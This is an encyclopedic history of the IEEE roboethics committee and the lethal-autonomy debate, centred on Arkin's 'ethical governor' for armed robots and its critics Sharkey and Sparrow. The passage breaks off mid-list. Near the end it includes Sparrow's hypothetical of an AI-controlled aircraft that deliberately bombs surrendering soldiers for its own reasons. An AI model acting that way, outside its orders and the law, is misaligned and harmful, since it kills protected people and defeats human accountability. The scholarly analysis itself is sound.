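# The IEEE Technical Committee on Roboethics and the debate over military robots and lethal autonomy

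## The committee and its workshops, 2004 to 2013

The Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) set up the Technical Committee on Roboethics in 2004 to get roboticists talking about the ethics of their own work. Roboethics here means the ethics of the people who design, build and use robots. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word in 2002. The committee later changed its name to the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics, became inactive, and restarted in 2024.

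The committee's remit included warfare from the first year, and the people around it came to disagree sharply about it. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, one of the first three members, went on to design software meant to keep a lethal robot within the laws of war. Critics led by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, accepted, as Arkin did, that armies would use robots, but argued that machines should not decide to kill. In 2009 four of these critics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

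On the committee's page, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (RAS) describes the committee's aim as providing a framework for raising and addressing ethical questions, and lists its methods as workshops, special sessions, publications and public lectures. The committee could put armed robots on a conference programme, but neither that page nor the older description that the philosopher Rafael Capurro copied into his survey, *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), mentions any power to commit the society to a position on them.

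### The weapons in question

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A tele-operated weapon also has nobody on board, but a human at a distance decides whether to fire. The armed robots that American forces used in the mid-2000s were mostly tele-operated. The best known was the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft.

Armed robots on the ground came later. In *Robots of death*, Sharkey (2008) reported that more than 4,000 robots were deployed in Iraq, a few of them newly armed. One of these was SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle from the American firm Foster-Miller that a soldier steered and fired by remote control. Sharkey also pointed to armed robot border guards in South Korea and Israel. The trend alarmed him, and American policy gave him some grounds for concern. Arkin noted in *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, a Georgia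 Tech essay from about 2007, that Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Unmanned vehicles need not be autonomous, but a force that size would give its owners a reason to want fewer operators per machine.

### Sanremo and the founding

The committee grew out of the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica in Genoa organised it with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) describes two days of debate among philosophers, jurists, sociologists, anthropologists and roboticists. Daniela Cerqui, one of the anthropologists, identified three positions among the participants. Some regarded their work as strictly technical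 and felt no social responsibility for it. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions, and a third group about long-term ones, such as the gap between rich and poor countries.

Neither Cerqui's examples nor the recorded session themes mention war. The themes, listed in IRI's *Roboethics*, a timeline kept by a robotics institute in Barcelona, run from "AI and Ethics" to "Robots for the Planet". Arkin, however, was thinking about war. In an interview with Ubois from about 2007, he named the Sanremo invitation as part of a "tipping point" in his thinking. Another part was a video his military colleagues had shown him, in which an Apache helicopter fired on suspected insurgents who were planting roadside bombs. He thought the first two killings were legitimate, but what the crew did next, on a superior's order, seemed to him to verge on a violation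 of the Geneva Convention. There was no robot in the video, but he said there could have been. At Sanremo he was among people from the Vatican and from Pugwash, the scientists' movement that grew up around nuclear disarmament, and found the experience "very educational".

According to *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010), the symposium proposed a technical committee, and the society established one the same year. Its first members and co-chairs were Paolo Dario of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, Arkin, and Kazuo Tanie of Japan. The committee's declared focus, as Capurro reproduces it, was first "the unintended warfare uses of robotics research results", then the preservation of human integrity in dealings with robotic and bionic systems, and the study of the concept of robot ethics.

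Because of the word "unintended", that first item covers a walking machine or navigation method that a civilian laboratory publishes and an army later adopts, but it hardly covers research that a defence ministry funds with battlefield use in mind. Arkin openly did the latter kind of research. He told Ubois that the Department of Defense had funded him since the beginning of his career and that he had no difficulty with this, so long as he could publish. Read literally, the remit left out the work of one of the three people appointed to carry it out, but the committee's workshops show that it never read the remit so narrowly.

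The committee's chairs changed within a few years. By about 2007 *Model behaviour*, an article in the magazine *The Engineer*, described Veruggio as the committee's chair. Capurro's copy of the committee's page lists Veruggio, Arkin and Atsuo Takanishi of Waseda University in Tokyo as chairs. By late 2009 Matthias Scheutz, then at Indiana University, was a chair with Takanishi and Veruggio, and Arkin was no longer listed. In 2011 Jorge Solis, also of Waseda, was a chair with Veruggio and Scheutz.

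### Barcelona, 2005

The committee's main venue was ICRA, the annual IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation. Dario, Arkin and Tanie held their first workshop there on 18 April 2005, in Barcelona. IRI keeps a full list of the seven talks. Veruggio spoke first, on the birth of roboethics, and the philosophers Roberto Cordeschi and Guglielmo Tamburrini followed with a talk on scientific method. Three case studies came next: Arkin on "Robotics and warfare", Dario on hybrid bionic systems, and Takanori Shibata on artificial emotional creatures. The last two talks covered cultural differences between Japan and Europe and the theology of joining natural with artificial parts.

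One of the seven talks had a title about armed robots, and the programme gives only that title. The closest guide to what Arkin may have argued is his essay of about 2007, in which he asked whether a robot should be able to "pull the trigger on its own", and whether robotic soldiers might be more humane than human ones if their designers could ensure that they strictly obeyed the laws of war. By then his laboratory was studying those questions for the US Army, so the essay may not reflect what he said in the earlier talk.

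Veruggio's own contribution survives as an extended abstract. It contrasted robots that help people with "intelligent" weapons that kill them, and put war under the heading of deliberate abuse and terrorism. His one substantive remark there was that war would be far less costly if nobody had to worry about human life. It follows, though he did not say so, that a government with no soldiers at risk has one less reason to avoid fighting. This argument applies equally to tele-operated and autonomous weapons, and better targeting software does not address it.

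Arkin told Ubois that the discussions at these early meetings were well-intentioned and free of anger, though some of his European colleagues held strong views on whether military robots were ethically valid at all. At the second-to-last robot ethics workshop he had attended before the interview, the biographers of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, presented Wiener's work. Wiener had refused military money and urged others to do the same. Arkin admired this stand but thought it had failed. In his view, Wiener's confrontational manner had set Wiener's whole field back and left the defence industry much as it was. Arkin said he preferred to "put a rudder into the ship", meaning to stay inside military research and try to steer it.

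### The EURON Roadmap, 2006

EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, rather than the committee, produced the fullest early statement on military robots from this circle. It funded the Roboethics Atelier, a week of discussions in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The two groups overlapped, since Veruggio's school coordinated the project and the committee's chairs met during the sessions. The resulting document, *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, surveys sensitive problems and draws on more than 50 contributors. In it, Veruggio (2006) states that the Atelier was not an institutional committee entitled to draw up a declaration of principles.

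Section 7.7 covers military robotics in about a page, nearly all of it in bullet points. The first category, "intelligent weapons", includes autonomous tanks, intelligent bombs and missiles, autonomous submarines, and unmanned aircraft including "remotely-piloted bombers". This list puts autonomous and tele-operated weapons together with no comment on the difference. The second category is robot soldiers, humanoids that could replace human troops one for one in urban combat, patrol and surveillance without any change to the surroundings or the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when it may use force). The last category is "superhumans", soldiers with exoskeletons and artificial senses.

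The Roadmap credits such systems with four benefits:

- tactical and operational superiority
- "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans"
- limited loss of human lives in the "Robotized Army"
- better performance from augmented soldiers than from ordinary ones

Arkin later built his research programme on the second of these ideas, but here the section only mentions it, without argument or evidence. The third concerns only the army that sends robots, which loses fewer of its own people. The section does not discuss whether fewer civilians or enemy soldiers die.

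The Roadmap's list of problems is longer. Robots may be unable to manage the "unstructured complexity" of a hostile scenario. Machine learning makes their behaviour unpredictable, and it is unclear who is liable when they do wrong or commit crimes. Humans in mixed teams may suffer psychologically, people may have trouble telling humans from robots, and augmented soldiers face overstress and dehumanisation. The first two problems directly affect the claimed ethical benefit, since a machine that misreads a scene will do harm however calm it is. The Roadmap does not weigh that benefit against these problems.

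The contributors recommend public debate on the problems facing democracies. They also want critical thinking and awareness among roboticists in military research programmes, so that these roboticists watch more closely for threats to humankind. Their third recommendation is to have working groups within existing organisations for compliance with international regulations. The recommendations do not include a ban, a moratorium, or even a requirement that a human approve each attack.

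Veruggio and his contributors are less restrained about civilian humanoids. In the same document, they call for international technical and legal rules that would let operators limit a robot's autonomy whenever its correct behaviour is not guaranteed, and would require each robot to carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. The military section has no equivalent of either measure, though both would seem to matter most where the robot is armed. The contributors most likely left them out because they regarded the subject as unfinished. In the companion article *Roboethics*, Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto (2006) call military robotics serious enough to deserve its own investigation, and mention in particular the use of robots against populations that have no such technology.

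### Rome, Kobe and Shanghai

Veruggio presented the Roadmap to the wider field at the committee's second ICRA workshop, in Rome on 14 April 2007. Dario was one of ICRA's general chairs that year, according to IEEE RAS's conference announcement. The workshop covered social, psychological, legal and medical questions, as well as warfare. No list of speakers has come to light for Rome or the next two workshops, nor has any record of who spoke on armed robots or what they argued. The available evidence is mostly the wording of the calls for papers.

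The organisers of the May 2009 workshop in Kobe, including Arkin and Veruggio, invited papers on the "warfare application of robotics" and suggested responsibility, international conventions and laws as angles. The announcement, carried by the Moral Machines blog as *Roboethics Workshop at IEEE Conference in Japan* (2008), gives the date as 19 May, while IRI gives 17 May. The call for the fourth workshop, in Shanghai on 13 May 2011, IEEE RAS's *Fourth Workshop on Roboethics*, lists "Military application of robotics (Acceptability, Advantages and Risks, Codes)". The Kobe call took the use of robots in war as given and focused on who is responsible for it and under which law, but the Shanghai call reopened the question of whether to use them at all by including "Acceptability".

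Two lines in two calls for papers are weak evidence of a change of mind, but the timing is consistent with one, since ICRAC was founded between the two workshops. The Shanghai organisers also listed algorithms for moral behaviour as a topic, and they hoped to develop rules for what they called roboethical quality insurance, to prevent unethical uses of robots. IRI's entry for the workshop contains the same hope but no mention of any resulting rules.

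### Veruggio on the "license to kill"

Veruggio gave the longest account of his own view in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview with Gerhard Dabringer that was online by November 2009. It appeared in 2010 in a book of conversations on unmanned systems that Dabringer edited for the Institut für Religion und Frieden in Austria. Operto, who was also interviewed, speaks mainly about the history of roboethics and about personal robots, while Veruggio answers the questions on war.

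Veruggio starts with engineering problems. A robot that learns and acts on its own will sometimes make decisions its designers could not have predicted. This unpredictability exists in every application, but in war its consequences are, in his word, "dramatic". Robots also perceive less well than humans, most importantly when telling friends and bystanders from foes. The laws of war call this the duty of discrimination, and Veruggio thought the robots of his day could not perform it. All software has bugs, he adds, and they are more dangerous in an armed robot than in a word processor. Lastly, an enemy might hack the machine and turn it against its owners.

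He also criticizes tele-operation. An operator who sees the battlefield on a screen may come to treat it as a video game, and may feel that the robot shares responsibility for what happens. Because these problems come from the human operator, keeping a human in charge of firing does not fully solve them.

Better technology or training might in time reduce all these objections. Veruggio's moral objection is different. He argues that only beings with reason and free will can bear moral responsibility, and that civilised societies have for that reason let only humans decide the fate of other humans. If he is right, no improvement in sensors or software will qualify a robot to make that decision. He then weakens the point, perhaps unintentionally, by borrowing a passage from ETHICBOTS, a European research project on the ethics of robots and bionic systems. According to that passage, ethics does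 not require human approval of every robotic action, and humans should hold the highest rank in the chain of control that is compatible with cost-benefit and risk analysis. A general could accept the second principle and still let a robot decide to fire, arguing that waiting for a human takes too long.

He argues that giving a robot a "license to kill" is so grave a step that no nation should take it alone, and that it calls for a thorough international debate. He proposes adding an "R" chapter, for robots, to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with guidelines for the use of robots in war. He expects some people to campaign to "ban the killer robots", and he places them at one end of a range of positions without joining them. He also insists that roboethics is a human ethics and has nothing to do with an "ethical chip" in the hardware or "ethical behavior" in the software.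 By that definition, Arkin's project, the best-known work by any of the committee's founders, falls outside the committee's subject.

### Scheutz's account, 2013

By the end of 2013 the committee was describing war as the field's starting topic. In *What Is Robot Ethics?*, a short article for the society's magazine, Scheutz (2013) writes that military robots were at first "a main focus of the discussion", especially whether and when autonomous robots should be allowed to use lethal force. He adds that other types, above all social robots, had grown in importance in recent years. This account fits the wider debate better than it fits the committee's own programmes, where war had been one topic among several since Barcelona. Roboticists also remained interested in armed robots. A month before the article appeared, the organisers of an evening *Mini-symposium on Military Applications of Robotics*,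 held close to the venue of another large robotics conference, asked researchers whether robotic weapons "should be banned or encouraged".

In Scheutz's main example, a care robot looks after an elderly person who is in agonising pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a human supervisor before giving any, but it cannot reach the supervisor. It must either break the rule or leave the person to suffer. Scheutz wants research on control architectures that would keep a robot from impermissible actions in such cases, and he asks whether a robot should ever be allowed to override its rules. Arkin had been working on control architectures of this kind for armed robots since the middle of the previous decade.

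## Arkin's ethical governor

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin proposed that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He did not expect such robots to be perfect, but he thought fewer civilians would die if they did better than the soldiers they replaced. He also thought that armies would eventually deploy autonomous robots anyway, so it was urgent to work out how to restrain them.

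The US Army Research Office funded the work for three years. According to Arkin's final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), the project had two aims. These were to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build an artificial "conscience", software that would keep a robot's actions within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. The project was small, paying for half the time of three graduate students, a tenth of Arkin's and part of an undergraduate's.

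### Soldiers as the yardstick

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), an article drawn from the book, gives six reasons why a robot might behave better than a soldier. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target's identity. Its designers can leave out the anger, fear and frustration that push soldiers towards crimes. It need not distort new information to fit its expectations, as people under stress tend to do. Arkin counts this tendency among the likely causes of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Future robots may have better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, and may combine information from more sources faster than any person could. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence alone might deter some.

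The point about self-preservation needs no technical advance, but it applies equally to a tele-operated weapon, whose operator is also out of danger, so Arkin has to rely on the points about emotion and perception to justify an autonomous weapon. He does argue, however, that distance causes its own problems, and he fears that crews in Nevada who drop bombs on Afghanistan may slip into "numbed killing".

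His main evidence on how soldiers behave was a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. The survey team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, an Army news release. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, either by damaging property without need or by hitting or kicking someone. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin also gives these results by service:

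| Survey response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on treating noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. That finding directly supports Arkin's point about emotion. The rest of the survey is weaker support because most of it concerns attitudes, and the 10% figure covers kicks and broken property but does not measure unlawful killing. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating someone.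 The survey team recommended better ethics training. Arkin doubted that training would be enough because he thought it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield.

The survey also describes a kind of war that Arkin excluded from his proposal, since the troops in Iraq were fighting an insurgency among civilians. In an interview with Dabringer (2010) in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, he said he would use autonomous weapons only in future, openly declared wars, after a warning to civilians, and not where many civilians are present. He gave countering snipers and clearing urban buildings as possible tasks and ruled out counterinsurgency. The troops' conduct in Iraq is fair evidence of human failings, but it does not show how soldiers would compare with a robot in the narrower conditions Arkin had in mind.

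### How the governor works

Arkin built the governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of his laboratory. He named it after James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the machine running within safe limits. The software sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and its actuators, which carry them out. Every lethal action must pass through it. If an action fails a test, the governor blocks it and notifies the operator and the robot's planning software of the rule it violated.

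In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner express the goal in set notation as ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, where ρ is the robot's response and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of all unethical lethal responses. The formula does not specify which responses belong in that set, so the governor evaluates each proposed attack in stages to determine whether it does.

The governor starts with the robot's perception system, which supplies a pair (p, λ) for each possible target, where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the system's certainty that the class is right. Mission planners set a threshold τ for each class in advance. If τ for combatants is 0.95 and λ is only 0.90, the robot is not allowed to fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better look. The threshold protects people only if the certainty figures are accurate. A robot whose certainty is 0.99 while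 it misidentifies one person in five will pass the test and shoot the wrong people.

The governor then turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these statements each time the controller proposes an action, and compares them with two sets of rules:

- **C-forbidden** is the set of active prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Every prohibition must come out false. A single true one blocks the attack.
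- **C-obligate** is the set of active obligations to use force, drawn from the rules of engagement for the mission. At least one must come out true.

A prohibition in the prototype reads "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark, the statement is true and the robot is forbidden to attack. The software keeps the laws of war in long-term memory and the orders for a particular mission in short-term memory. Any change to the long-term memory needs special two-key permission.

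The second set requires the robot to have an obligation to attack, even when the attack would be lawful. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that an unmanned system should use lethal force only when its orders require it, partly because this makes responsibility easier to trace. If nobody has written an obligation that fits the situation, the robot does nothing. A gap that affects the prohibitions is more dangerous. If a hospital is missing from both the map and the sensor data, the rule that protects hospitals is not triggered, and the attack can go ahead.

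An attack that passes both tests must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage sought. Arkin's team based this stage on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to try to reduce harm to civilians as well as avoid aiming at them. The software starts with the most effective weapon available and checks the points from which the robot could release it. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage for each of the others, and selects the point with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is still too high, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets the requirement, it blocks the attack.

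What counts as too high depends on the target's military necessity, a rating of its importance from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
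| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The team made up these values so that the prototype had something to run on, but the table shows how much the governor leaves to human judgement. Somebody has to rate each target and decide how many deaths count as "low". A rating of 5 removes the limit, leaving only the prohibitions and the search for the least harmful release point.

### Two simulated attacks

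The team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set route through two kill zones, looking for enemy troops and vehicles. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs. The programmers set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. No target on the route was especially important, and the programmers rated military necessity at 2.

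In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor generates statements that the target is a group of troops, that the robot has identified it, and that it is within the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark. The prototype counts a cemetery as cultural property, so the prohibition on attacking near such property applies. The governor blocks the attack without testing the obligations, because it tests the prohibitions first, and the drone resumes its mission.

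This rule protects the men only because they are in a cemetery, and it would not have stopped the drone if they had gathered for the funeral in an open field. Arkin and colleagues note that the scenario re-enacts an event that the Associated Press reported in September 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor reached the same decision as the people in charge that day, so the scenario is no evidence that a robot would show more restraint than they did.

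In the second, harder scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the target itself, and the mission's orders require the drone to engage enemy convoys, so the governor looks for a way to attack. In the team's invented weapon statistics, a GBU-12 has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire has a 20% chance and can kill civilians up to 20 feet away.

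The search begins with the bomb. Some release points would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building, which would cause more harm than necessity level 2 allows. Eventually the software finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It classes this as low collateral damage, which the table allows at level 2, so the drone attacks. The table would have forbidden the same attack at level 1.

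A Hellfire might have spared the taxi, though with a much smaller chance of destroying the convoy. The software did not evaluate that option, because it moves to a weaker weapon only when the stronger one has no acceptable release point. It minimises civilian harm for the weapon it has chosen, without checking whether a weaker one would cause less. A programmer could easily reverse the order, but the search routine would still have a moral choice built into it, between a better chance of destroying the convoy and a lower risk to the taxi.

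Both runs came out as the rules required, which shows that software can apply a short list of legal rules consistently to a described scene. The simulator supplied the description, so the drone did not have to use a real camera to tell a fighter from a mourner, or a military truck from a civilian one. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research, and Arkin and colleagues later described it as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to surpass people at it eventually because of better sensors, faster processing and networks that share data.

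Until that happens, the governor cannot be used to test the book's thesis. Soldiers who break the laws of war sometimes know who is a civilian, and a robot without their anger might do better in those cases. In other cases they misidentify people, and there a robot's perception matters more than its rules. The simulations did not compare the governor with human soldiers in either kind of case. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" and said it was too early to know whether the venture would succeed.

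### The other three components

The governor acts at the last moment, after the controller has proposed an attack. Arkin also wanted the controller's behaviours to produce only permissible attacks, which he called ethical behavioural control. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of lecture slides on the book, extends the comparison with Watt's engine: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" Arkin described his design for ethical behavioural control as "initial thoughts", and his final report to the Army lists working prototypes of the other three components but not of this one.

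The ethical adaptor deals with attacks that go wrong. After each strike, the robot compares the actual damage with the damage it predicted and adds to a number that the designers call guilt, though they do not claim that the robot feels anything. As the number passes a series of thresholds, the software disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. The number cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

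Arkin and colleagues work through an example in which guilt has a maximum of 100. A simulated robot drops a bomb after predicting no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Each death adds 1 to the robot's guilt, underestimating the casualties by one level adds 50, and underestimating the structural damage by one level adds 25. The sum is multiplied by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance, giving 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. This level of guilt disables the robot's bombs. The robot then attacks a second target with a missile and kills more civilians than predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum, and it loses the use of all its weapons.

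The designers acknowledged that they chose these weights arbitrarily. With these weights, the deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the robot's prediction errors. A robot that correctly predicted it would kill civilians, within the limit for its mission, would accumulate guilt slowly and keep its weapons for longer. The adaptor also acts only after something has gone wrong, and in the example civilians die in two separate attacks before the robot is fully disarmed.

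The last component, the responsibility advisor, is meant to ensure that a human is responsible for what the robot does. Before a mission, the operator logs in, selects an approved mission, and reads and accepts each obligation to use force. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility. Arkin told Dabringer that a human is always at fault for a robot's illegal act, whether a user, commander, politician, designer or manufacturer.

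The advisor also handles overrides. One person can stop the robot from firing, but overriding a prohibition on firing requires two people with separate codes. When they do this, the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". That would make the governor's prohibitions final, but it would not protect a civilian whom the governor had misclassified as a combatant.

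In their modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right rules for two missions. One was the cemetery scenario. The other was based on the Apache helicopter video that had troubled Arkin, and for that mission the program reminded the user of the duties owed to prisoners and the wounded. Later experiments would have to test whether such reminders change what real operators do.

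The team wrote its account of the advisor for the committee's Kobe workshop in May 2009. The record of the Rome workshop is incomplete, but Arkin's final report lists a talk he gave there in 2007, "Lethality and Autonomous Robots: An Ethical Stance". He thus presented the project at the committee's workshops, among other places, as it developed.

### From drones to Parkinson's disease

No armed force is known to have fielded the governor. The Army project ended with prototypes in simulation. Arkin and colleagues described their work as "proof of concept only", with rules that were not meant to cover the needs of a real battlefield.

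The idea moved into healthcare. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2017) describe a version for a robot that assists people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that a caregiver misreads the patient's feelings and the relationship suffers. The robot is meant to notice when the two people's emotional states seem mismatched, and the governor is meant to help protect the dignity of both. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin confirms that the project draws on the ethical architecture he had developed for the military. The National Science Foundation funded the project, and Scheutz, the former chair of the committee, who was by then at Tufts University, collaborated on it.

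Arkin and colleagues could use fairly simple logic for the military governor because the laws of war and the rules of engagement already state what a soldier must and must not do. They expected healthcare software to need a richer logic of permissions and obligations, since nobody has written comparable rules for how a robot should treat a patient.

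## The critics and the founding of ICRAC

Arkin's critics answered him in print before his book came out. In 2009 *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* ran a special section on military robots with articles from both sides. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, argued for arms control. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that engineers should help human operators make better decisions instead of handing decisions to software. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin listed eleven objections to his own project, including unclear responsibility and robots "running amok". He thought that careful design or a narrow choice of missions could address some of them, but said he lacked the space to discuss each one.

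The fuller exchange is in the interviews that Dabringer published in 2010 with Arkin, Sparrow, Asaro, Sharkey and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann. They were interviewed separately, so some of Arkin's answers come from his later articles.

### Sharkey's objections to the governor

Sharkey's main objection was that the governor would lack reliable input. He told Dabringer that no robot could sense or reason well enough to tell combatants from civilians, and that a system of rules is pointless if its input is wrong. Better cameras would not be enough, because the law does not define a civilian clearly enough to program. The Geneva Conventions rely on common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

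Arkin agreed with Sharkey about the robots of the day but not about future ones. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expected robots to outdo soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and saw no fundamental scientific barrier. The two men bet a pint of beer on whether the technology for discrimination would be in operation within 25 years. Arkin said it would, and Sharkey thought this too optimistic. Sharkey described the bet in 2009, so it runs until about 2034. It may be hard to settle even then, because the terms he gave do not specify how well the technology must work or where, and recognising a tank in a desert is much easier than recognising an insurgent in a market.

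Sharkey argued that proportionality has no objective measure that a computer could calculate, and depends on a commander's experience and judgement. He described a drone strike on a village that was meant to kill an al-Qaeda leader. Senior officers reportedly knew that children were likely to die and thought the target worth it. Children died, and DNA tests later showed the leader had not been there. Sharkey asked whether the commander would have made the same calculation after hearing that a party of American schoolchildren might be visiting.

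The example supports his claim that there is no agreed number to compute, but it also supports Arkin's claim that people judge these things badly. Arkin's ethical governor does not resolve the matter, because it looks for the least harmful way to carry out an attack and leaves people to rate the target's importance. In 2013 Arkin answered that existing law forbids anyone to use such a weapon until it can demonstrate adequate discrimination and proportionality. This leaves open how anyone would measure whether a weapon had met that condition.

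Sharkey also thought the governor's rules were too absolute. He cited reports of American troops who let insurgents pass with a coffin and took off their helmets out of respect. A programmer would have to foresee every such exception, and Sharkey suspected that the list might be infinite. Sparrow made the same point with an enemy tank, which is normally a lawful target. But its crew may have surrendered, or the tank may be too damaged to be a threat or may have just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren.

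Arkin replied with "bounded morality", the idea that a robot needs only enough moral competence for the narrow missions it was built for. In his half of a 2015 debate in Communications of the ACM, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he added guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone to his earlier proposals of sniper and building-clearing missions. Such limits would remove many of the exceptions but not all of them, since a robot clearing a room may meet a wounded man or one who is trying to surrender. Arkin counted recognising such people among the unsolved problems.

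Sharkey added that a robot without anger also lacks sympathy, compassion and remorse, which he thought soldiers needed to fight justly, above all against insurgents in cities. Arkin told Dabringer that he hoped to model compassion and empathy, but for robots that look after children and the elderly. For battlefield robots, his argument relied on their freedom to take risks, such as waiting under fire to find out whether someone is hostile.

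Waiting could save a civilian whom the robot cannot identify with certainty, but it would not help an enemy soldier whom the law allows the robot to kill and whom a person might have spared. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have disputed the figure. Arkin took it as a sign that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit", but it could equally reflect a reluctance to kill, which a robot would not have.

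Sharkey accepted that soldiers make mistakes and behave unethically, but said they can at least be held accountable. A robot has a long chain of manufacturers, programmers, designers, generals and operators behind it. Arkin insisted that a human is always responsible and built the governor's responsibility advisor to make clear who that is. In the Ubois interview, which Fondazione Bassetti published, he considered a commander who switches off the robot's rules. He said commanders can also order human troops to commit crimes, and that tampering with a robot would leave a clear line of responsibility. This is a good answer for deliberate crimes, but a weaker one for cases where everyone in the chain did their job properly and the robot still killed the wrong people.

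Sharkey's remaining worry was that the promise of an ethical robot might calm political opposition to autonomous weapons, so that they came into use before the ethics worked. Arkin had included this danger in his list for the magazine, as the risk that the military would co-opt his research to justify other agendas, but he did not answer it there directly. He argued instead that armies will use any good robotics research that is published openly, whoever paid for it, so researchers should help to manage the results. The only alternative he saw was to give up robotics research, which he did not favour.

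Despite his criticisms, Sharkey thought Arkin's intentions were good and agreed that armed autonomous robots seemed inevitable. If they were, he conceded, "work like this will be needed". He would still have preferred to spend the money on better ethical training for troops, closer monitoring and greater accountability.

### Who answers for a robot's decision

Sparrow (2007) had already made a stronger argument, based on responsibility. *Killer Robots* starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow gives several reasons for this. To kill people without anyone accepting responsibility is to treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Without a responsible person, there is nobody to prosecute for a war crime, which removes a restraint on how people fight.

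He then imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no error. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** The machine learns from experience and forms its own aims, so they could not have predicted what it would do.
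- **The commanding officer.** The officer ordered the aircraft into action but did not order or foresee this attack.
- **The machine.** It made the decision, but it is hard to see what punishing it would mean, or whether it could suffer or feel remorse.

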